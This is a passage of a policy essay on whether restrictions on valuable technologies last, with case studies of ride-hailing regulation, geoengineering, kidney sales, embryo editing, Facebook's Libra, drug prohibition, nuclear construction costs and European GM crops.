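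The federal limits could return. In January 2026 the director of NIH said the agency would soon seek comment on ways to reduce or replace its reliance on human embryonic stem cells, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. Scientists will probably object, but outside clinical trials there are hardly any patients on embryonic stem cell treatments who could join them.

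### Uber in New York

Uber already had many users when New York tried to limit it. In July 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted the city council to hold the growth of companies like Uber to 1% while the city spent a year studying traffic. Uber was dispatching about 25,000 cars in the city, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis, according to *Battle between NY mayor, Uber heats up on eve of vote* (Lemire, 2015).

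Fortune (2015) reported that Uber bought television advertisements, staged a protest and added an option to its app that showed the delays it said the cap would cause. It also sent letters and automated phone calls to voters in important council districts. Many of the advertisements featured black and Hispanic riders and drivers from outside Manhattan, an important part of the mayor's support. Others drew attention to the money the mayor had received from the taxi industry. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with Uber. The day before the vote, the city dropped the cap and settled for a four-month study.

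Uber lost three years later, in August 2018, when the council voted 39 to 6 to stop licensing new ride-hailing cars for a year, except wheelchair-accessible ones, and to let the city set minimum pay for drivers. By then about 80,000 cars were completing 17 million rides a month (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). Uber had emailed nearly 5 million New Yorkers to warn them of higher prices and longer waits. The city extended the freeze in 2019.

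Uber's proven value was much greater in 2018 than in 2015, so a lack of users can't explain the defeat. But users had less to lose in 2018. Both proposals left existing cars on the road, but in 2015 the service was still spreading outside Manhattan, and riders there would have waited longer for it to reach them. By 2018 most riders could already get a car quickly, so the value of each additional car had probably fallen. Another 10,000 cars might have shortened the wait by a minute or so, and few people will phone a council member about that.

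Uber's growth had also helped to create opposition to further growth, including among some of its own drivers. More cars meant fewer fares for each driver, so a freeze protected those who already had a licence, and the pay rule offered them a raise. The Christian Science Monitor's *NYC moves to regulate app-based ride services with cap on vehicles* quotes the founder of the Independent Drivers Guild, a group that Uber had helped to fund, welcoming the vote on behalf of more than 65,000 working families. In 2015 Uber could present the cap as a favour to taxi owners, but in 2018 the public was reading about jammed streets and six drivers who had killed themselves as incomes fell.

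### Proposition 22

California's dispute with the same industry threatened more of what users and drivers already had. Assembly Bill 5, a state labour law signed in September 2019, made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Drivers would probably have become employees, with rights such as unemployment insurance. The law did not limit ride-hailing itself, but it would have made each ride more expensive to provide. When a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply in August 2020, both threatened to suspend service in the state.

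The companies wrote their own law, Proposition 22, and put it to voters in November 2020. It kept drivers as contractors but gave them limited benefits. Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash each gave an initial $30 million (California Secretary of State, 2020). By the election, supporters had raised $202.9 million and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020), which calls this the most expensive ballot campaign in the state's history. The measure passed with 58% of the vote.

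The formula for the cost of delay helps explain such a large sum. If a $200 million campaign raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it is worth paying for when defeat would cost the companies at least $1 billion. They probably had far more than that at stake. Uber's shares rose by almost 15% the day after the vote, adding about $9 billion to the company's value, while the American market rose by about 2%.

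Factors other than money helped Uber win in California after losing in New York. New York council members who voted for the freeze took nothing from existing riders and promised drivers more pay. Californians heard that their rides would cost more and that many drivers would lose their work. It was also easier for the companies to win in California because they could choose the wording of the ballot measure and appeal to their customers as voters, whereas in New York they had to persuade politicians.

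Supporters of Proposition 22 raised about six times what the 2004 stem cell campaign cost. This fits the idea that companies fight harder to protect existing revenue than anyone fights for a distant cure, though two campaigns sixteen years apart are thin evidence. The value of ride-hailing was also only partly proven. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, so its investors were in effect paying part of the cost of each ride in the hope of later profits, and some riders would not have paid the full price.

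### How to measure value without hindsight

Judging a technology's value by its eventual sales can put a case on the wrong side of the argument. California's stem cells look nearly worthless if judged by royalties, so the lifting of the federal limits seems to count against the claim that valuable technologies escape restrictions. If they are judged by the forecasts of 2004, the same event seems to support the claim. The reverse is true of supersonic airliners, which stayed restricted. Their sales make them look like a poor product, which fits the claim, but the forecasts, which later failed, make them look valuable, which counts against it.

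A fairer method is to estimate a technology's value at a date before the outcome was known, using only what people could have known then. The date depends on the outcome being studied. Gilbert's sceptical study came too late to affect the 2004 vote, but it belongs in any estimate of what stem cells seemed to be worth when Obama lifted the limits in 2009. Forecasts, share prices, orders and existing use can all serve as evidence, and each has its own bias.

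Forecasts of a technology's value often come from people who want a particular answer, so it matters who paid for them and which assumptions produce most of the total. Orders are better evidence if the customer would lose a large deposit by cancelling. Existing use is harder to exaggerate, but discounts can inflate it, and it is weak evidence of the value of a technology that has barely reached the market. For AI companies, present revenue and hoped-for revenue need separate estimates.

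Share prices are useful because investors lose money if they are wrong, but the prices can swing wildly. Forty Seven, a cancer company that grew out of research California had supported with $45 million, was trading at $5.53 a share in October 2019. Five months later the drug company Gilead offered $95.50 a share, according to the California Stem Cell Report (2020), and it paid $4.9 billion for the company. Capitol Weekly reported that Gilead later abandoned Forty Seven's treatment. An average price over a year or more is a safer measure than the price on any one day.

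A share price also reflects investors' guesses about the restriction. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion without a ban and $4 billion with one. If investors think a ban is 50% likely, the company will trade at about $7 billion, which understates the value of the unrestricted technology by $3 billion. The best price to use is therefore one from before anybody seriously proposed the ban. Later sales can show whether the forecasts were accurate, but they can't replace the earlier evidence, because the restriction may have reduced sales.

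## Restrictions that held against strong demand

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for what it calls resisted temptations, cases in which someone might have expected to capture a lot of value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms or ethical concerns that wouldn't directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied geoengineering, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and nuclear power (where restriction may itself have raised the cost). His colleague Rick Korzekwa summarised the results.

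### Geoengineering

Heninger looked at the most discussed kind of geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Volcanoes can have the same effect, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by roughly half a degree.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of solar geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year. It estimates that avoiding most of the forecast damage from climate change would be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, would probably cost $100 billion a year or less.

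Heninger then asked what each possible buyer would gain. For large countries, he estimated a net benefit of around $10 billion a year, based on the tens of billions of dollars they already spend on climate policy each year and what they think they gain from it. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. Oil companies might want to protect their market, but he judged from their spending on green investments and climate denial that they would gain little.

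These are rough guesses, but the two sets of numbers are so far apart that precision hardly matters. In the earlier formula for the cost of delay, the best-placed country's share, s, is at most 1%. This is why Korzekwa is mainly unsure about who could collect the value, and can't tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

For most of this time opponents relied on professional norms and local protest, not laws. Until 2006 climate scientists had a taboo on publishing about geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, the number passed 50 a year by 2009. Outdoor experiments were harder to carry out than publishing. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin 2026) describes how Harvard researchers planned from 2015 to release chalk-like particles from a balloon, met resistance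 from Indigenous and environmental groups over a test flight in Sweden, and gave up in 2024. That May the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop a test that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds. Governments won't deploy the technology without evidence that it is safe, and nobody can collect that evidence as long as opponents can stop experiments.

Two companies have tried to make money from solar geoengineering. One of them, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. After Mexico announced that it would ban the practice, the company moved to Nevada and California. In 2025 it told the Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons in total, far too little to affect the climate. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

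Stardust Solutions is more serious. It has raised $75 million since 2023 and is seeking patents on silica particles, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). In a 2023 presentation to investors, it projected revenue of about $1.5 billion a year from full deployment, possibly by 2035, though it says the presentation is out of date. That is at most 0.15% of Heninger's estimate of the global benefit, but it would still give one company a strong reason to lobby. According to E&E News' *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*, Stardust has already approached Congress, and says it wants oversight and isn't seeking money or discussing specific laws. Evading restrictions wouldn't help it, because its only likely customers are governments. It had hoped to begin contained outdoor tests in April 2026, but SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*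 says it has no current plans for any.

American states have added laws to the norms against geoengineering. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 and three outright bans, in Tennessee (2024), Florida and Louisiana (both 2025). Florida made geoengineering a felony with fines of up to $100,000, although nobody had ever tried it there. Some supporters believe that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. Most of the bills fail. In the 2026 session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Florida's ban cost no local business anything, so it is weak evidence of how a ban would fare against a company with customers.

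Demand for geoengineering may be growing. A British government agency is spending £57 million on research that may include a few small outdoor experiments. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former United Nations official who says ministries of agriculture, trade and defence have begun to take an interest. More than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik in October, according to *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026). So far, though, geoengineering shows only that a restriction can last when the social value is enormous and the capturable value is small.

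### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers infect a small group of volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for some of a larger group to catch the disease, as they would in an ordinary trial. This can give an answer in weeks. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the value forgone from challenge trials during covid as $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

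The upper dollar figure is hard to believe if the trials would have saved only a month or two, and the lower figures are more plausible. The world economy produced about $7 trillion a month in 2020, and losses from the pandemic were only part of that. Vaccine was also scarce at first, so earlier approval would not have protected everybody a month sooner.

Ethics boards at universities and hospitals enforce the norm, and they can stop a trial before it starts. American law has required these boards since 1974. Korzekwa suspects that if Pfizer had ignored them and deliberately infected people, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. He counts at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, compared with about 6,000 trials of treatments and vaccines for covid alone.

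But the boards don't reject every trial that deliberately infects volunteers. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes such trials as standard practice for vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever, and in 2025 Lindert, Mann and colleagues published one for an mRNA flu vaccine. In early 2021 British researchers infected volunteers with covid, though to study the disease rather than test a vaccine. The restriction that held in 2020 was therefore narrow, and the vaccine makers, who expected to sell their doses anyway, never pushed hard against it.

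### Paid kidney donation

Kidneys are a better test because patients want them desperately and someone could clearly profit from selling them. In 1983 a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, proposed to buy kidneys from poor people and sell them to patients. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which makes buying or selling an organ for transplant a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

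About 90,000 Americans are now waiting for a kidney. Surgeons transplant fewer than 30,000 a year, about 6,500 of them from living donors, and thousands of patients die or become too ill for surgery while they wait. Dialysis keeps patients alive, but most live longer and better with a transplant.

The economists Gary Becker and Julio Elías estimated in 2007 that a payment of about $15,200 would persuade enough people to sell a kidney. They added up three things:

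- $5,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, valuing a life at $5 million
- $2,700 for about four weeks of lost earnings
- $7,500 for a possible loss of quality of life.

The $15,200 estimate assumed a risk of death several times higher than the true one, but many people would want far more than that sum to give up an organ. In a 2016 study, Philip Held and colleagues assumed a payment of $45,000 per living donor and still calculated that paying donors would save American taxpayers about $12 billion a year, because the government pays for most dialysis. The projected savings depend on a large increase in supply that nobody has observed in the United States. Supporters of payment produced both studies.

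Criminal cases also show that buyers will pay a great deal for an illegal transplant. In 2011 Levy Izhak Rosenbaum admitted arranging three for American patients, who had paid him at least $120,000 each. He told an undercover agent that donors got about $10,000, so a broker can keep most of the payment.

Iran has shown that a legal market in kidneys can work on a national scale. Since 1988, sellers there have received a payment from the government and a larger one from the patient, through a patients' association. Iranian doctors reported in 2006 that the system had eliminated the waiting list by 1999, though critics say many poor patients never got onto the list. Most sellers are poor, and in several surveys many said they regretted the sale.

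The American ban on organ sales has lasted more than forty years because a transplant needs a surgical team, a hospital and lifelong medical care. A surgeon who took part in a sale would risk losing their career for a single fee. Some patients go abroad, and estimates from around 2007 put illegal sales at 5–10% of kidney transplants worldwide, but few buyers and sellers can arrange an illegal transplant safely.

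It is harder to explain why patients haven't forced Congress to change the law, the way AIDS patients forced the FDA to change its procedures. Kidney patients can hope for a relative's kidney or wait on dialysis, so the ban doesn't obviously condemn each of them. Many transplant doctors and patient charities also opposed payment, fearing that it would exploit the poor or discourage unpaid donation. The economist Alvin Roth uses the term "repugnance" for this kind of obstacle, where some people object to a trade even though both parties are willing. He helped design exchanges in which two patients with incompatible donors swap donors, and Congress confirmed in 2007 that these are legal because no money changes hands.

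The US ban on kidney sales has lasted despite the large value that could be captured by lifting it, including savings for the government that enforces it. This is strong evidence against the view that strong demand always ends restrictions. The evidence would be slightly stronger if the ban had closed an established market, but Americans had none before 1984, so nobody had profits to defend.

### Heritable genome editing and cloning

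In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes their own children could inherit. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for such trials.

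Medical demand for embryo editing is weaker than it looks. Doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing his sperm. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose one without the disease. Only a few couples, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, can't produce such an embryo.

Many more parents might pay for a taller or cleverer child, and American companies already charge thousands of dollars for embryo tests that they say predict such traits. But thousands of genes affect intelligence, each very slightly, and nobody can yet edit enough of them safely, so the commercial value of editing for enhancement is still a forecast.

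Investors have started to fund companies based on that forecast. At least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, have formed to develop embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it won't attempt a pregnancy until research shows that editing is safe. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

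Other companies want the restriction to stay. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents makers of gene therapies, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year international moratorium. Its members mostly treat patients without changing what those patients' children inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. A group of prominent scientists had also called for a temporary moratorium in 2019. Fertility clinics are the natural place to enforce a moratorium, because a clinic has to implant every edited embryo.

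Restrictions on human cloning have a longer record. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a child. Barnett and colleagues reply that the benefits of cloning arrive too slowly for it to test whether restrictions hold against strong demand. That may be true for a country that hoped to breed better scientists, but a clinic would collect its fee before the child was born. An American company already charges about $50,000 to clone a dog. If wealthy people wanted cloned children as much as they want cloned pets, a clinic could profit within a year.

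A better defence of Barnett and colleagues' position is that hardly anybody seems to want a cloned child, and that infertile couples have other ways to have children. If so, cloning is a poor test of their claim because demand is low, whatever the timescale. Slow payoffs also can't explain the ban on buying kidneys, since a transplant helps the patient within days. They could reply that a kidney gives no country an economic or military advantage. That would protect their claim, but it would then no longer cover most of what people buy and sell.

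### Facebook's Libra

Unlike many drug companies and laboratories, Facebook had plenty of money for a long fight with a government. In June 2019 it announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to launch in 2020 with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Assets in ordinary currencies would back each coin. The potential demand was large, because Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users and many people who send money abroad lose 6% or 7% of it in fees.

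Governments feared that a private currency on this scale could weaken their control of money and help criminals. On the day Facebook announced Libra, the American congresswoman Maxine Waters asked the company to stop work on it. France said it would block Libra in Europe. In October two senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning them to expect close scrutiny of all their payment business if they took part. All three withdrew within days, as PayPal already had.

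Facebook cut the plan back to coins tied to single currencies, renamed it Diem, and moved it from Switzerland to the United States to work with a regulated bank. It still couldn't get the government's approval. In January 2022 the project sold its assets for about $200 million, having never launched the coin. David Marcus, who had led the project and is hardly a neutral source, later said that politicians killed it even though it had addressed every regulatory concern.

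Regulators could stop Libra without any legislature passing a law against it, because a payment system meant for billions of users needs licences and the support of banks and card companies, which had existing business to lose. So did Facebook. Its revenue was about $70 billion a year, nearly all from advertising, and in July 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion fine over privacy. Libra's profits were uncertain, and a long fight with governments could have put Facebook's main business at risk.

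People's demand for Libra was also never tested. Most Americans and Europeans could already pay each other cheaply by card or app. Other companies met the demand for digital dollars in general, and their coins grew from a few billion dollars in 2019 to more than $250 billion by mid-2025, when Congress passed a law to regulate them. The law makes it hard for large companies outside finance to issue their own coins. Governments stopped Facebook, a very visible company, while the technology spread through smaller ones, and even the restriction on Facebook hasn't yet lasted ten years.

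### Recreational drugs

Demand for illegal drugs is strong. The RAND Corporation estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. Companies once sold some of these drugs openly, including Bayer, which sold heroin as a cough medicine from 1898. The United States restricted heroin and cocaine in 1914, and more than a century later, selling either for recreational use remains illegal almost everywhere.

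Traffickers now collect the money from drug sales. They can't lobby Congress openly, and repeal would ruin many of them, since legal companies could produce the same drugs for a fraction of the price. Enforcement works very well against legal companies but badly against dealers, because drugs are small, easy to hide and profitable enough that new dealers replace those who are arrested.

Whether drug prohibition counts as a lasting slowdown depends on how much people would use if drugs were legal, which nobody knows. America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 provides limited evidence. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its level before the ban, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years. If bans on other drugs work similarly, they keep use well below its unrestricted level even with an enormous illegal market.

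Cannabis is the partial exception. Colorado and Washington voted to legalise it in 2012, and about half of American states have now done so. Companies and state treasuries can earn money from legal sales, so both have an interest in keeping cannabis legal. The number of daily or near-daily users rose from under a million in 1992 to almost 18 million in 2022, according to a study by Jonathan Caulkins. The rise began before legalisation, and changing attitudes probably caused some of it, but it suggests that the old laws had been holding back a lot of use.

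### What the lasting restrictions have in common

The restrictions that held best applied at a stage where the technology required the cooperation of a licensed professional or institution with much else to lose. A surgeon, a fertility clinic or a university has a reputation and a regular income that one forbidden project could destroy. The same kind of law stops pharmaceutical companies from selling banned drugs but does not stop drug dealers, who have no licence to lose.

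Dependence on universities and grants can't be enough by itself to make a restriction last. American biologists in the 1970s depended on both, yet their restrictions soon loosened. A restriction is much easier to keep when the people with the necessary skills support it, and most of those biologists wanted to do the experiments. By contrast, many transplant doctors opposed buying kidneys, most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and gene therapy companies asked for a moratorium on edited babies.

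Except for drugs, the restrictions also came before anyone had built a large business on the technology, so a ban on kidney sales or edited embryos didn't hurt any company's shareholders, employees or regular customers. People who wanted a kidney or an edited embryo often had a partial substitute, such as dialysis or embryo testing, which made the restriction easier to bear.

Finally, a country that kept these restrictions did not fall behind one that lifted them. Iran, for example, gained no power over the United States by allowing payments to kidney donors, which the United States bans. Geoengineering could become an exception, since one country could cool the whole planet without the consent of others. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. That would give them a reason to deploy it that the scientists'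 taboo has not had to withstand before.

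## Whether restrictions lower the value of what they restrict

Most of the restrictions that lasted began before anyone had built a large business on the technology, so nobody knows how large that business would have become. This is a problem for the claim that restrictions last because the technology is worth little. A restriction can make a good technology look like a poor one by closing markets and discouraging research. This reverse causation could affect any comparison that measures value after the restriction began.

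### A worked example

Suppose two technologies could each earn $10 billion a year. The first faces no restriction and earns the full amount. A government closes 60% of the second one's market, which leaves $4 billion. Its makers now have less to gain from improving it, so they cut their research, and the product ends up worse than it would have been. Its income then falls by another quarter, to $3 billion.

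The two technologies began with equal value, and the restriction caused the whole $7 billion difference between them. An observer who later sees that the restricted technology is worth much less than the free one may wrongly conclude that the restriction survived because hardly anyone wanted the product. She couldn't detect the mistake from sales figures, because a technology that would have earned only $3 billion in an open market would have the same sales.

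Even repeal wouldn't reveal the original value straight away. The closed part of the market would reopen, but the missing research would still not have been done, so the technology would earn $7.5 billion.

The restriction also becomes easier to keep. At first it costs the makers $6 billion a year. Once the product has fallen behind, repeal would raise their annual income only from $3 billion to $7.5 billion, so they have a quarter less to gain from it. Some makers will also have closed or moved into other work.

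AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants. Builders therefore learned less about building cheaply and safely, and the high cost then discouraged further building.

### What reactors cost to build

Barnett and colleagues attribute America's retreat from nuclear power to the availability of close substitutes, such as coal and gas. If restrictions made nuclear power expensive, that explanation partly reverses cause and effect.

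Researchers usually compare reactors by *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if the builders could finish it overnight and pay no interest. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses their data to compare countries, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

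- **United States.** Costs rose from roughly $1,000 in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after 1979. Construction took 40 to 60 months for plants finished in the 1960s and often 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s.
- **France.** The state utility built 34 reactors of one design, typically in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within that series. They rose more when it moved to larger and more complex designs.
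- **South Korea.** The first reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500. Costs fell to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, then rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for the latest ones in the data.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, think the data suggest that it does. Leaving out interest makes projects that take many years look cheaper than they were. The French figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and with full interest the French reactors cost €106 billion instead of €73 billion. The Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor has checked them. Outside South Korea, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards.

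French reactors became more expensive even though the government strongly supported nuclear power and France had nothing like the American system of contested licences, so hostile regulation can't be the only cause of rising costs. But the American increase was so much larger that it needs further explanation.

### How much regulation added in the United States

According to Pielke, the American regulator had issued 21 guides on acceptable design and construction by 1971 and 143 by 1978. It often applied changes to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

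Licensing also took longer. In 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that construction permit reviews took an average of 14 months for permits issued before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it. But reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the whole cause.

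In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactors that were under construction then and later finished had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The regulator's changes, to which Pielke attributes this premium, probably explain only part of it. The plants still unfinished in 1979 included those that were already running late, and costs varied a great deal under the same federal rules. St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

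*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined why nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Pielke reports its finding that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules create a lot of this work, but so do bad management and unfinished designs. According to MIT News, the study found that safety rules were only one of numerous causes. It also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although experience should have lowered the cost.

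Coal plants offer a rough control for nuclear plants, because their builders also faced more expensive labour and materials and new environmental rules. Lang, an Australian researcher, notes in the published version of his paper on nuclear learning rates that the cost of American coal plants less than doubled after 1968, while the cost of reactors begun between 1968 and 1978 rose about sevenfold. If general pressures no more than doubled the cost of both, factors specific to nuclear power multiplied its cost by at least 3.5. Nuclear regulation was surely one of those factors, but so were larger, more complicated reactors and the American practice of designing almost every plant from scratch.

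AI Impacts' claim that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive is therefore too strong. The entire increase between the 1960s and the most expensive plants was about tenfold, so oversight would have to explain nearly all of it. Some of the extra cost may also have made plants safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to review later reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents a month, though he warns that his data can't prove that the longer reviews were the reason.

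### Lang's estimate of lost learning

In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, fitted this pattern to the data that Lovering and colleagues had collected:

**C = a × X^b**

Here C is the overnight cost per kilowatt, X is the total capacity of all reactors whose construction has started worldwide, and a and b are constants Lang fitted to the data. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate, the share of the cost saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^b.

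The cost per kilowatt of American reactors fell 23% with each doubling of world capacity until the total reached 32 gigawatts in the late 1960s. After that, it rose 94% with each doubling. By 2015 the total was 497 gigawatts, almost four doublings later. If the early trend had continued, the cost would have fallen from about $1,000 per kilowatt to about $350 ($1,000 × 0.77^4). The actual American cost was about $3,900.

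Lang doesn't try to establish why the trend reversed, though he suspects public fear of nuclear power and the political response to it. The early trend may also be a poor guide to what was possible. Koomey and colleagues point out that it relies on demonstration reactors, many of them tiny, and on a group of plants sold between 1964 and 1967. Manufacturers sold those later plants at fixed prices and lost heavily, so the prices understated construction costs. Some of the early savings came from building bigger reactors, and size can't keep growing at that pace. A reactor at $350 per kilowatt would also be much cheaper than a gas-fired plant, even though a gas-fired plant needs no reactor vessel or containment building.

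Lang's best evidence that fast learning could have continued is South Korea, where he finds a learning rate of 33% since 1972. But he measures Korean costs against the world's total capacity, which grew slowly in those years. Measured against South Korea's own total capacity, the rate was 12%.

The dispute about learning matters less than it seems to, because the further saving that Lang thinks the industry missed accounts for only about $650 of the roughly $3,550 gap between Lang's $350 and the actual $3,900. The other $2,900 or so is the increase from the level of the late 1960s. Even with no more learning, a reactor at 1960s prices would have cost about a quarter of what it did in 2015. The important question is therefore how much of the increase came from regulation, which Lang's curve can't show.

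### What modified crops earn where farmers can plant them

Most European farmers weren't allowed to plant genetically modified crops, so the fact that they didn't is little evidence of what the crops would be worth to them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of modified soya, maize and cotton around the world. On average, farmers who grew the modified crops used 37% less pesticide, harvested 22% more and made 68% more profit.

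The profit figure can be so much larger than the yield figure because Klümper and Qaim count profit as sales minus variable costs, such as seed and pesticide. If a farmer sells $1,000 worth of maize and has $680 in variable costs, her profit is $320. If her harvest grows 22% at the same cost, her profit rises 69%, to $540.

The averages combine crops with very different results. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25% and profits by 69%. Weedkiller-tolerant crops raised yields by 9%, and their effect on profit varied so much between studies that it could have been anything from a 25% fall to a 153% rise. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk (2014), in *What are the farm-level effects of GMOs?*, calls the analysis decent and says it mostly confirms what people in the field already knew. Kathage (2014), who has worked with Qaim on Indian cotton, defends combining such different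 crops only because public debate and regulators also group them together, and would prefer to judge each seed separately.

Farmers who try new seeds first may also be better farmers with better land, so some of the measured gain may come from these advantages rather than the seed. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone has made this criticism of studies of Indian cotton. Klümper and Qaim partly answer it by noting that studies which allowed for other differences between farms found larger yield gains. They also found no sign that industry funding inflated the results. But papers in academic journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies did. Klümper and Qaim suspect that campaign groups' reports understated the gains, while a critic could suspect that journals preferred impressive results.

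Profit gains were about 60 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. Farmers in the tropics lose more of their crop to insects, and they often pay less for modified seed because companies hold no patent there. The average gain of 68% is therefore far more than a typical French or German farmer could have expected.

### The departure of European crop research

European research on genetically modified crops shrank after governments stopped approving them. Companies and universities applied for more than 200 field trials a year in the EU in the late 1990s, but the number fell by about three-quarters over the next few years. It recovered slightly in the 2000s, then dropped again to around ten a year by the late 2010s. In a survey that the European Commission's research centre published in 2003, many companies said they had cancelled projects because the law was unclear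 and the market was uncertain.

BASF kept trying for longer than most companies, waiting more than ten years for permission to grow its genetically modified starch potato, Amflora, which it got in March 2010. In January 2012 it announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina and stop developing crops meant only for Europe, though it kept some research in Berlin and Ghent. It said further investment made no business sense because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

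That explanation mixes low demand with restriction, and BASF had no reason to separate them. Amflora was never going to be a large product, since BASF hoped for only €20 million to €30 million a year in licence fees. BASF's other potato, Fortuna, is better evidence of lost value. It resisted late blight, a disease that European growers spray against many times a season. BASF applied for approval in 2011 and gave up in January 2013, so nobody found out how many farmers would have bought it.

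The effect of restrictions on which products companies develop is the hardest part of reverse causation to measure. The genetically modified crops that European shoppers found useless were mostly designed for American farmers. If companies had expected to sell in Europe, they might have developed more crops that Europeans wanted.

### Forecasts from before the restriction

Estimates of a technology's value made before a restriction began can't reflect the damage the restriction did to that value. For supersonic airliners, this earlier evidence favours low commercial value as the explanation for the slowdown, because most airlines had given up their options to buy the aircraft before the overland ban took effect.

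The evidence on nuclear power favours reverse causation, in which restrictions lower a technology's value, but it is not clear-cut. In 1977 an international group, the Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, projected that the world would have between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Even in 2015 it had only 383 gigawatts. But American rules had already been tightening for seven years by 1977, and the group warned that delays could hold nuclear power well below its projection.

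Orders are better evidence of a technology's value to buyers than projections are. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, so they evidently still thought nuclear power was worth buying three years after the rules began to tighten. They ordered only a handful after 1974. The oil crisis had pushed up the price of energy, and electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, so they needed fewer plants of any kind. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. This history suggests that lower demand for electricity was partly responsible for the fall in orders.

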